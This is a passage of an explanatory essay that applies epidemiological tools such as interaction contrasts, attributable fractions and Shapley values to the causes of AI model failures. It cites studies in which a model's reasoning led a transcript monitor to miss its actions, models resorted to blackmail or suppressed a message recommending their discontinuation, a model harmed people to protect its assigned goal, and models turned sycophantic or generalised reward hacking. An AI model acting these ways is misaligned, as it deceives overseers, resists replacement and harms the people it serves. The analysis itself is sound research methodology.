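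The two explanations are also not fully independent, because a model's reasoning can make a safeguard fail. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

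## Measuring whether the causes depend on one another

A developer may know from tests that two factors both matter, but not whether they cause failures separately or only together. A factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the factors, can help answer this. Two factors that are each on or off give four combinations, one for each cell of the AND/OR table. Each cell now holds a failure rate.

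Suppose a developer suspects two causes of a failure. Factor A is a defective reward signal, and factor B is the reuse of earlier models' outputs as training data. The developer trains four models that differ only in which of these factors are present, gives each the same prompts, and counts the failures per 1,000 prompts.

| | Outputs not reused | Outputs reused (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reward | 1 | 5 |
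| Defective reward (A) | 10 | 35 |

The numbers come from a lung cancer table in *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023), where A is smoking and B is asbestos.

If the effects simply added up, we would expect 14 failures with both factors: 1 in the background, 9 more from A and 4 more from B. The developer finds 35, which leaves 21 unaccounted for. This excess is the interaction contrast. Write p₁₁ for the rate with both factors, p₁₀ for A alone, p₀₁ for B alone and p₀₀ for neither. Then

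p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21

The last term corrects for subtracting the background failure rate twice, since the rates for A alone and B alone both include it.

The contrast combines the sampling errors of four rates, so estimating it precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent runs per model, its 95% interval is about 7 to 35. With 10,000, it narrows to roughly 17 to 25. More prompts don't reduce the noise between training runs, though. If the model with both factors turns out badly by chance, the result looks exactly like an interaction. To rule this out, the developer would have to train several models for each cell.

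The developer also needs to set both factors deliberately. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the hypothetical example of a drug whose effect varies with hair colour only because hair colour is associated with a gene that influences the effect. Dyeing a patient's hair would not change what the drug does. A developer who compares existing models instead of training new ones can make a similar mistake, concluding that reused outputs make the defective reward more harmful when the real reason is that the models trained on them are also newer or larger.

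### Adding or multiplying

A alone makes failures ten times as common and B alone makes them five times as common. If these effects multiplied, A and B together would make failures 50 times as common, or 50 per 1,000. The actual figure is 35, which is more than we would expect if the effects added and less than if they multiplied.

Real data show the same pattern. VanderWeele and Knol use figures from a 1986 study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The contrast is positive, at about 3 percentage points, but the combined risk is only 0.78 times what multiplication predicts. They point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. So a developer who says that two causes "interact" without naming a scale has said only that both have an effect.

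Differences in failure rates are usually more useful than ratios for deciding what to do. Suppose the developer has two models trained on reused outputs, one with the defective reward and one with the sound reward, and can retrain only one of them on clean data. Retraining the model with the defective reward cuts its failures from 35 to 10 per 1,000, which prevents 25. Retraining the model with the sound reward cuts its failures from 5 to 1 per 1,000, which prevents only 4, even though this is a fivefold reduction and the other is 3.5-fold.

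There is a case for using a third scale, log-odds, when the aim is to understand the model. The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability of no failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measure effects this way in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They note that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, though the first is a much bigger relative change. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% is about the same change in log-odds, since the odds roughly double each time.

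### Testing whether some failures need both factors

The contrast averages over many runs, but finding out whether any causal pie contains both A and B requires reasoning about individual runs. VanderWeele and Robins worked out the conditions for doing so.

Hold everything about a run fixed except A and B, including the random draws. With both factors present, 35 runs in 1,000 fail. At most 10 of those would also have failed with A alone, and at most 5 with B alone. That leaves at least 20 that fail with both factors but with neither one by itself. In general, if

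p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0

then at least one sufficient cause contains both factors. The size of the difference is also a lower limit on how common such runs are. If we subtract p₀₀ as well, the answer is 19, so at least 19 runs in 1,000 fail when both factors are present and in no other condition.

If neither factor ever prevents a failure, we can add p₀₀ back and require only a positive interaction contrast. This makes no difference in the running example, but it often does when failures are common. With rates of 10, 20, 20 and 35, the contrast is 5 while the stricter difference is −5. The developer can then conclude that some failures need both factors only by assuming that neither factor ever prevents a failure.

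No experiment of this kind can verify that assumption. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible that smoking never protects anyone from lung cancer, but not that alcohol never protects anyone from a stroke. The assumption is doubtful for language models. When Järviniemi and colleagues added irrelevant material to their test scenarios, Anthropic's models misbehaved more and Meta's misbehaved less. Even a factor with no average effect may change an early word in an answer and so prevent a failure in that run. Developers should generally use the stricter condition.

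Failing the test proves little about whether the causes depend on one another. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people in which nobody falls ill without exposure, one of the two falls ill with either exposure alone, and both fall ill with both exposures. The effects add up exactly, so the contrast is zero. Each person may be sensitive to a different exposure, or either exposure may be enough to make the first person ill while the second needs both. The data would be the same in both cases.

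The same ambiguity affects the running example. If neither factor ever prevents a failure, the contrast equals the number of runs that need both factors minus the number for which either one is enough. At most 4 runs per 1,000 can be of the second kind, because B alone adds only 4 failures. So between 21 and 25 runs per 1,000 need both factors, and the four rates cannot narrow that range further. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine possible classes of pie for two factors, since each factor can be present, absent or irrelevant. Without the assumption that neither factor prevents failures, the ambiguity is greater, because four rates are too few to determine the sizes of all nine classes.

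Passing the test doesn't show that the factors act on each other, either. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a disease develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One factor raises the first probability to 2%, and another raises the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. These figures pass even the strictest test, although neither factor changes what the other does.

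AI agents often fail in stages too. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, placed the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in simulated offices where it could keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. They expressed the rate of harmful actions as how often the model resolved the conflict multiplied by how often its resolutions were harmful. When the model had to find the relevant messages itself, it acted harmfully in only 2.8% of runs, mainly because 84% of runs never reached a resolution. A factor that made the model better at searching and another that made it more willing to do harm could therefore pass the test for a shared pie even if they had no connection inside the network.

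### How a threshold creates conjunctions

Suppose two factors each multiply the odds of a failure by ten, whether or not the other is present. Their effects add in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. The table shows the resulting failure rates for a model with a low baseline failure rate and for one with a baseline of 50%.

| Odds with neither factor | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction contrast |
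|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | +7.2 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 99.0% | −32.8 points |

Each factor does exactly the same thing in both rows, but together they look like an AND in the first row and an OR in the second. In the first row, neither factor does much alone, and removing either one from a model that has both eliminates most of the failures. In the second row, one factor is nearly enough, and the other adds little.

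To see why, suppose every run has a score made up of the model's general tendency to fail, a push from each factor that is present, and luck. The run fails if its score crosses a threshold. In the rare-failure model, about 0.1% of runs have such bad luck that they fail with or without the factors. Another 0.9% fail if either factor is present, and a further 8.1% fail only if both are. The contrast of 7.2 points is the difference between 8.1 and 0.9.

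In 8.1% of runs, the failure would not have happened if either factor had been missing. By the definition of a cause used here, both factors caused those failures, whichever scale is used to measure the interaction. But the interaction disappears in log-odds, and a developer who had measured each factor separately could have predicted the 9.1% without testing the two together. It is sensible to conclude that the conjunction is real but needs no special explanation. The developer has no reason to search the network for a mechanism that combines a bad reward with reused data, because any two factors that both push toward failure would have produced the same pattern.

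In the running example, the failure rate with both factors present was 35 per 1,000. It would have been about 48 if their effects had added in log-odds. On that scale, each factor slightly weakens the other's effect, even though at least 20 runs in 1,000 fail only when both are present.

There is some evidence that language models weigh things in roughly this additive way. Jaipersaud and Creager paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts, and asked Qwen to choose between doing the harm and losing the goal. They calculated the log-odds of each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. They also had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A weighted sum of the two scores explained about 56% of the variation in the log-odds for conflicts held out from the fitting.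 Including an interaction term raised this only to about 59%.

The scores left out a good deal. Estimating a separate effect for every goal and every harm instead, still without any interaction, raised the figure to 81%. Adding one pattern of interaction raised it to 89%. So there was some interaction, but most of the variation was additive.

The model's choices were much more extreme than its scores. In a follow-up test that asked it to act on its choice, its rate of harmful action was close to 0 in 62 of the conflicts and close to 1 in 135. Making the goal slightly more important would therefore hardly have changed the rate in most conflicts, but could have changed it a lot in the few near the threshold. All of these results come from a single model, and mostly from prompts a few lines long.

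### Three cells out of four

Some of the best-known experiments on misbehaving models are factorial experiments that leave out one combination of factors. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code that the prompts had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on topics unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. They also trained two kinds of control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code with a benign educational purpose. According to *Follow the Gradient (2026)*, neither kind showed the same effect.

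The two factors are the insecure code and the lack of a benign purpose. The missing cell, p₀₀, is secure code with an educational purpose, but the stricter test doesn't need it. If the misalignment rates of the two controls add up to less than the main model's rate, at least one pie contains both factors. There must be other slices too, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)* reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

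Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking has the same structure. The wider misbehaviour apparently required both the hacking and the lack of permission for it. The missing combination is a model that had permission to hack but never did, and again the stricter test does not require it.

If insecure code has no effect when it comes with a benign purpose, the code and its purpose interact on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol call this a pure interaction, and give the example of a group of genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer only in smokers. But "no effect" is hard to establish when failures are rare. In the rare-failure row of the threshold table, each factor alone raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. At a 1% rate, a test with 50 prompts has a 60% chance of finding no failures. An investigator could easily conclude that neither factor has an effect alone, when each one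 multiplies the odds of failure by ten.

One way around this is to read the model's probabilities instead of counting its failures, as Jaipersaud and Creager did. A shift from 0.1% to 1% is then visible without thousands of runs. The method works only if the probability of a choice predicts what the model goes on to do, which it did in their follow-up test. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after they inserted the harmful answer, and about 3% after they inserted the refusal. But that test offered the model only two actions, and an agent working for hours has many more.

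### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Lynch and colleagues tested how models behave when their assigned goal conflicts with their employer's plans, and when the employer is about to replace them. Models in that study resorted to blackmail. Järviniemi and colleagues adapted some of that study's scenarios and varied the same two factors, along with ten others, across 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 test environments. The behaviours were mostly milder than blackmail, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

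Both factors tended to increase misbehaviour, as in the earlier study, but the evidence was more consistent for goal conflict. Large effects from stating a goal or adding a conflict were in the expected direction 92% of the time, while the effects of threats were less consistent. The analysis assumed that each factor shifts the log-odds of misbehaviour by the same amount regardless of the others, so it cannot show whether a threat has a larger effect when the model also has a conflicting goal. The researchers tested a few interactions involving a different factor, whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything, and found none that were significant. They didn't investigate interactions further because they expected them to be smaller than the main effects and harder to measure.

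That expectation may be right in log-odds, but even if the goal conflict and the threat don't interact on that scale, some runs could fail only because both were present.

The effect of goal conflict also depended on the scenario. In one environment, a manager tells the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehaviour. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email unless there was a goal conflict. Part of the reason for the difference is that Claude often asked the manager to confirm the request first, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation. When the researchers left out this environment and three others in which the misbehaviour was debatable, the effect of goal conflict on the more capable models shrank greatly. So an average across environments can make goal conflict look like a general cause of misbehaviour when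 much of its effect comes from one setting.

### Why nobody tests every combination

Each additional on/off factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors give 1,024. If the factors are changes to training, testing every combination requires training 1,024 models, or several times as many to average out noise.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small changes to the training process independently, then evaluates a model that combines them. The April update that led to the sycophancy incident included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. With three changes, there are eight possible models, including the existing one. Testing each change alone and then all three together covers five models, counting the existing one, and leaves out the three pairs. Such a test can show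 that the combination is worse than the separate effects would predict, but not which changes are responsible.

In this case it could not show even that much, because OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The rollback didn't separate the effects of the changes either, because it reversed the whole update at once. OpenAI suspects that the changes combined to cause the problem, but reports no factorial test.

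OpenAI's explanation fits the threshold picture well. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If several changes each weaken the same safeguard a little, each can look harmless alone, and the failure appears only when enough of them accumulate. The changes would not need to affect one another in any other way.

Testing a carefully chosen half of the combinations requires fewer tests, but it can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. Suppose that a failure needs both A and B, and that C is irrelevant. The developer tests four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Only the last one fails. Half of the tests with C fail and none of those without it do, and the same is true of A and of B. To distinguish C from the real causes, the developer would need at least one more test,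 with A and B but not C.

Factors in the prompt are much easier to vary. The 12 factors that Järviniemi and colleagues studied have between two and eight settings each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. They sampled from these by choosing each factor's setting at random for every run, so each run provides information about all 12 factors and some, though much less, about every pair. They collected an average of about 2,500 runs per model and environment. At the frequencies they chose for the settings, only about 155 of those runs would have had neither a goal conflict nor a threat. For combinations of three or four factors, the number of runs quickly becomes too small to be useful.

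We can get a rough idea of what such a design misses. For a few models and environments, the researchers repeated individual combinations of settings 30 times to estimate how predictable the failures were from the settings. A version of their additive analysis with some extra factors captured about half of what was predictable, though this varied widely between cases. Interactions may account for some of the rest, but in at least one case the likely cause of the gap was a random choice of materials that the analysis had left out.

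The way researchers build a scenario can also create an apparent interaction. Misbehaviour is often so rare that they have to adjust the scenario until they see some. If they do this with both a goal conflict and a threat in place, they will keep the details that happen to make the model fail under those conditions. When they later remove either factor, the failure rate drops partly because nobody tuned the scenario for the new conditions. The rate with both factors is then too high relative to the rates in the other three conditions, which inflates the interaction contrast. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

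## Working out how much of a failure each factor explains

Once a developer knows the failure rate for each combination of factors, people will want to know how much of the failure each factor explains. Epidemiologists answer with the attributable fraction, the share of failures that would not occur if a given factor were removed and all else stayed the same:

attributable fraction = (current rate − rate without the factor) ÷ current rate

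In the running example, the model trained with both a defective reward and reused outputs fails 35 times per 1,000 prompts. The failure rates of the other three models show how much removing one or both of these factors would change that rate.

| Change | Failures left per 1,000 | Failures prevented | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the defective reward (A) | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| Remove the reused outputs (B) | 10 | 25 | 71% |
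| Remove both | 1 | 34 | 97% |

The "rate without the factor" has to be the rate the same system would have if someone removed the factor. Other systems that lack the factor may differ for unrelated reasons. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, warn that a purely statistical version of the fraction could attribute heart disease to doctor visits.

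Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, describes two common readings of the fraction. Some people read it as the share of a disease that a factor accounts for, as though each case had only one cause. Others read it as the share that eliminating the factor would prevent. The second reading is safer, but Levine argues that it makes sense only if there is a specific way to eliminate the factor's effect without changing anything else. Diet and exercise, gene therapy, and liposuction could all reduce obesity, but their effects on deaths would be very different. Similarly, a developer can delete a defective reward, correct it, or give it less weight, and the resulting models may fail at different rates. The 86% in the table applies only to replacing the defective reward with a sound one.

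### Why the fractions add up to more than 100%

The fractions for A and B sum to 157%. Removing A prevents 30 failures and removing B prevents 25, which makes 55, although only 35 occur. Some failures need both factors, so either removal prevents them and they count towards both fractions. To find how many count twice, add up what the two single removals prevent and subtract what the joint removal prevents:

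(p₁₁ − p₀₁) + (p₁₁ − p₁₀) − (p₁₁ − p₀₀) = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 21

This is the interaction contrast again. As a share of the 35 failures it is 60%, exactly the gap between 157% and 97%.

When two causes can largely substitute for each other, the contrast is negative and the fractions add up to less than the share of failures that removing both causes would prevent. In the threshold example with a 50% baseline, two factors together raised the failure rate to 99%. Removing both would prevent about half of the failures, but removing either one would prevent only 8%. A developer who looked at the factors one at a time might dismiss both.

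People have long expected the shares attributed to different causes to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland recall an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Their conclusion would follow only if each case of cancer had a single cause.

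Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, discusses a famous 1981 table in which the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the shares of US cancer deaths due to tobacco, diet and other factors. Their best estimates added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that such shares can overlap and hoped nobody would add them up, but people did. When Peto published a nearly identical table in 1985, it had a new line giving the total as "200 or more" percent.

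The shares of failures that different factors explain can add up to more than 100%. In the running example, the reward explains 86% of the failures and the reused outputs explain 71%, so the reward's share does not limit everything else to 14%.

A mismatch in the total can also come from a calculation error. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have a different one that triples it, and nobody has both. Applying a standard formula to each exposure separately gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to about 54%, although the two exposures together account for only 44%. The mismatch arises because the formula treats everyone without the first exposure as having the baseline risk, when some of them have the second. With the correct average risk, the fractions are 11% and 33%, which sum to 44%, although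 the paper presents the example as a case where fractions don't add up. A developer who estimates each cause's share in a separate experiment, with a different baseline each time, can easily make the same mistake.

### Why a factor's fraction can change when the factor does not

Suppose training gives a model a habit that causes failures only when the prompt contains a certain line. Of every 1,000 runs with that line, 20 fail because of the habit, and 1 in every 1,000 runs overall fails for unrelated reasons. If 5% of runs contain the line, the overall failure rate is 2 per 1,000 and the habit explains half of it. If the developer then adds the line to every system prompt, the rate rises to 21 per 1,000 and the habit explains 95% of it. The habit's share rises, even though the habit hasn't changed, because the line, its causal complement, has become more common.

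Phenylketonuria, the classic example, causes disability only when both the genes and the diet are present, so, as Krieger notes, that disability is 100% genetic and 100% environmental. If doctors find the babies with these genes and change their diet, the genes explain less of the intellectual disability from all causes, even though they remain just as common.

Which factor looks important also depends on what varies. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks in chickens, a trait that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet.

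The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whom Krieger quotes, pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Pretraining poses the same problem. Every conversation with a given model depends on the same pretraining, so comparing those conversations cannot reveal its effect, however large. To see that effect, an investigator would need to compare the model with one that had different pretraining.

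A very broad factor can also have a large fraction without explaining much. Levine notes that the fraction for breast cancer would be 100% if being over 15 counted as a risk factor. For language models, "the training data" is a similarly broad factor, which would account for almost every failure but give the developer very little idea of what to change.

### Lewontin's argument against dividing the blame

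Some critics reject the idea of giving each cause a share. Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argues that this is conceptually impossible when causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall is due to each man by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick.

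In the running example, leaving backup causes aside, 9 failures require the defective reward but not the reused outputs, and 4 require the reused outputs but not the defective reward. We can assign each of these 13 failures to a single factor. The other 21 require both factors, so we can't divide them between the two.

Scientists often try to get around this by asking how much of the *variation* in an outcome each factor explains. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population studied. A gene that everyone shares explains none of the variation, however much it affects the outcome. Fixing one factor can even increase the total variation, if it is fixed at a level where the other factor has an unusually large effect.

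Krieger gives a recent example of the confusion. In 2015 Tomasetti and Vogelstein found that the number of stem-cell divisions in a tissue explained about 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues. Their finding led to the widely reported claim that two thirds of cancer is bad luck. Weinberg and Zaykin replied with a thought experiment in which a new carcinogen doubles the rate of every type of cancer. The carcinogen would cause half of all cases, yet the 65% would not change, because the risk in every tissue would rise in the same proportion.

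The same caution applies to Jaipersaud and Creager's finding that their scores for goals and harms explained about 56% of the variation in a model's choices. The figure measures how well the scores predict which conflicts lead to harmful choices, not the share of those choices that the goals and harms caused.

Lewontin would rather study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four failure rates are a small table of this kind. If a developer publishes all four, readers can work out the effect of removing either factor or both, which they cannot do from a single percentage.

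### Failures a factor took part in

A factor can also help cause failures that would have happened without it. In 1988 Greenland and Robins separated excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal role. In the pie model used in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, a case is etiologic if the person became ill from a pie that contains the exposure. It is also an excess case if no pie without the exposure would have been completed later in the study. The attributable fraction, as defined here, counts only excess cases. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* notes that the two counts can differ greatly, because an exposure may only make a case happen earlier.

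When AI agents work for many hours, a factor can cause a failure without changing how many runs fail. Suppose a misleading instruction leads an agent to attack an outside system in the third hour. Without the instruction, it would have attacked in the tenth hour because its task was impossible. The instruction caused the third-hour attack. Removing it would reduce the number of runs with an attack in a five-hour test, but not in a 30-hour test. Developers should therefore state how long the runs were when they report an attributable fraction.

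In the running example, removing the defective reward prevents 30 of the 35 failures. The other 5 would have happened anyway, but the reward may still have produced some of them. If the reward never prevents a failure, it contributed to between 30 and 35 of the failures (86% to 100%). For the reused outputs, the range is 71% to 100%. For either of the two redundant factors in the threshold example, it is 8% to 100%, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. Failure rates alone cannot narrow these ranges, so the investigator needs evidence about what happened inside the model.

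A developer assessing a repair needs to know how many failures it would prevent, while a researcher studying how defective rewards affect models needs to know how many failures those rewards contributed to. Levine says the attributable fraction is usually a large underestimate of the second number.

### Averaging over the order of removal

Despite Lewontin's argument, there is a systematic way to divide the blame. Ferguson and colleagues credit Eide and Gefeller with introducing it to epidemiology in 1995. We remove the factors one at a time and count how many further failures each removal prevents. The total is the same in any order, but each factor's count depends on the order, so we average its counts over all possible orders.

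| Order of removal | Credit to the reward (A) | Credit to the reused outputs (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| B, then A | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Average | 19.5 | 14.5 | 34 |

The averages are 56% of the 35 failures for the reward and 41% for the reused outputs. The remaining 3% is the background. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide gains among cooperating players.

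With this method, the shares add up to what removing every factor would achieve, and nobody has to choose the order of removal. It is also practical with many factors. Ferguson and colleagues applied it to ten risk factors for stroke, which can be removed in about 3.6 million orders, and they recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders.

However, it does not answer Lewontin's objection. Each factor receives the failures it causes on its own, plus half of the 21 that need both, but nothing about the model makes an equal split correct. We could instead divide the 21 in proportion to the separate effects, 9 to 4. The reward would then receive 67% and the reused outputs 30%, which also sum to 97%.

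The average also doesn't predict the effect of any removal. Removing the reward prevents 30 failures if the reused outputs are still there and 9 if they are already gone, whereas the average is 19.5.

The shares also depend on how finely we describe the factors, so a developer could make a reward look less important by describing the data pipeline in more detail. Suppose the developer splits the reuse of outputs into two factors: copying old outputs into the training data and failing to filter them. If reuse has an effect only when both occur, the 21 joint failures now need three factors, and each factor gets a third of them. The reward's share falls from 56% to 46%, and the two data factors get 26% each, even though the model has not changed and removing the reward would still prevent 86% of its failures.

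*Weighing the Causal Pies in Case-Control Studies* (2010) gives a weight to each class of pie instead of each factor, so it does not split the joint failures between the factors. In the running example, the weights are 3% for the background, 26% for the reward without the reused outputs, 11% for the reused outputs without the reward, and 60% for the two together. They sum to 100%, and they show that either repair would prevent most of the failures. The method assumes that no factor reduces the risk and that joint effects are never smaller than the sum of the separate ones. If there are backup causes, the true share of failures that need both factors could be as high as 71%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* extends the method to summary statistics, so an outsider could in principle apply it to a developer's published rates.

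### Dividing a behaviour among training examples

Researchers also try to attribute a model's output to individual examples in its training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without an example, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of examples. A common shortcut, called an influence function, uses the trained model to estimate how its output would change if one example counted slightly less in training. To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, people often add up the individual estimates.

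Adding up the effects of removing each example separately can badly misjudge the effect of removing them all. Suppose the data include 200 examples that mention goblins, and a model needs about 50 of them to pick up the habit of mentioning goblins. Removing any one example changes nothing, so each scores zero and the total is zero, even though removing all 200 would end the habit. Averaging each example's effect over different orders of removal does not solve this. It gives each example an equal share, so 100 of them appear to explain half of the behaviour, but removing those 100 would not change it because the other 100 are enough to teach the habit.

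In 2019 Koh and colleagues compared summed influence scores with the actual effects of removing groups of training examples. The scores ranked the groups well by the size of their effect, but were often far off on the size. In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom published MAGIC, a method that calculates how a small change in an example's weight would carry through the entire training run. It predicts the effect of removing data much more accurately than earlier methods. But it still adds up individual effects, so it may be less accurate for a large group of similar examples than for small random groups.

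For a habit like mentioning goblins, training with and without the whole group would be more informative, but the developer would have to decide what belongs to the group. OpenAI found that its models overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins and gremlins, but that most of their mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### How much the Nerdy personality explains

OpenAI's figures are detailed enough to calculate an attributable fraction for the Nerdy personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Krieger gives a formula for data of this kind:

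attributable fraction = share of cases with the factor × (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

Here that is 66.7% × 77 ÷ 78, or about 66%. If the Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins only as often as the others, about 66% of the mentions would have disappeared.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* said that the Nerdy personality "drove" 66.7% of goblin mentions. This counts every goblin in a Nerdy response as an effect of the personality, even those that would have appeared without it. The figure is nearly right here only because the risk ratio is so large. A setting that accounted for 60% of responses and 66.7% of mentions would explain only 17% of the mentions.

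The 66% estimate also rests on the assumption that people who chose Nerdy would otherwise have had ordinary conversations. They may have asked more about fantasy games, for example. But even if their questions would have produced ten times the usual number of goblin mentions under any personality, Nerdy would still explain about 58% of all goblin mentions. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the setting mattered a great deal.

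After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, the creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, as the calculation predicts. The 66% figure applies only to removing a setting from a model that has already been trained, so it is consistent with the later increase in GPT-5.5, which launched without Nerdy. GPT-5.5 was a new model that had learned the habit during its own training.

### How much the training reward explains

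OpenAI has not said what share of the goblins the reward caused. To calculate that, it would need a model trained in the same way but without the reward. The 76.2% from OpenAI's audit is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how many of the goblins came from the reward.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. If nothing else changed at the time, the new model explains 64% of the uses of "goblin" after the launch and 34% of the uses of "gremlin". Those fractions include the effect of everything that was new about GPT-5.1, so they don't show how much the reward alone explains.

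OpenAI's best evidence about the reward comes from tracking mentions during training. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. If mentions became *k* times as common both with and without the prompt, and the reward caused all of this growth, it explains (*k* − 1)/*k* of the mentions in each case. That would be half if mentions doubled and 80% if they grew fivefold.

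The fractions for the prompt and the reward would then overlap heavily. With fivefold growth, removing the prompt would prevent 66% of the mentions and removing the reward would prevent 80%, but removing both would prevent only 93%.

OpenAI also argued that if the goblins were just a broad internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The uneven spread is a good reason to look for something special about Nerdy, but it doesn't show that internet text contributed little. The same text influences every response, so it could have contributed a lot to the goblins overall even though it can't explain why some responses contain more of them than others.

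The reward's share is also hard to work out because removing one factor can change another. Diet, for example, affects blood pressure as well as the risk of stroke, as Ferguson and colleagues point out. They define "removing" a factor as imagining a population that never had it. For a reward whose effects pass from one model to the next, it matters a great deal whether the developer never used it or stops using it now.

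Suppose, with invented numbers, that models mention goblins once per 1,000 responses without any special cause. The reward adds 8 mentions per 1,000 in each generation, and training on the previous model's outputs adds half of that model's excess over the baseline of 1. The first model then has 9 mentions per 1,000, the second has 13, and the third has 15.

| Change | Mentions per 1,000 in the third model | Attributable fraction |
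|---|---|---|
| Never use the reward in any generation | 1 | 93% |
| Drop the reward for the third model only | 7 | 53% |
| Keep the reward but filter the reused outputs for the third model | 9 | 40% |
| Drop the reward and filter the outputs for the third model | 1 | 93% |

Of the third model's goblins, 93% exist because of the reward, but dropping the reward for the third model would remove only the 53% that don't come through the reused outputs. The other 40% would remain because they reach the third model through those outputs.

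## Deciding whether one factor deserves to be called the root cause

Attributable fractions alone cannot identify a root cause, because several factors can each explain most of a failure, as the defective reward and the reused outputs do in the running example. A developer who calls the reward "the root cause" needs another reason for choosing it over the reused outputs.

Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a lit match, but almost everyone says the match caused it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that we have no good philosophical reason to single out one condition this way, since the real cause is the whole set of conditions. Later philosophers have mostly looked for such a reason.

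### Why we name the match

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people reserve the word "cause" for deliberate human acts and for departures from the normal course of things. When a fire breaks out, nobody mentions oxygen as the cause, because oxygen is normal almost everywhere. But if a fire started because oxygen leaked into a factory process that had to stay free of it, we would say the leak caused the fire. What counts as normal depends on who is asking. A peasant may blame a famine on drought, while a world food authority that expects droughts may blame the government for failing to store food.

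In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people tend to call a factor the cause when it departs from what usually happens or from what is supposed to happen. In one of their experiments, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, and people mostly said that the red wire caused the short circuit. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because we look for causes partly to find something to change, and fixing whatever is out of order is usually better than changing a part that works as intended.

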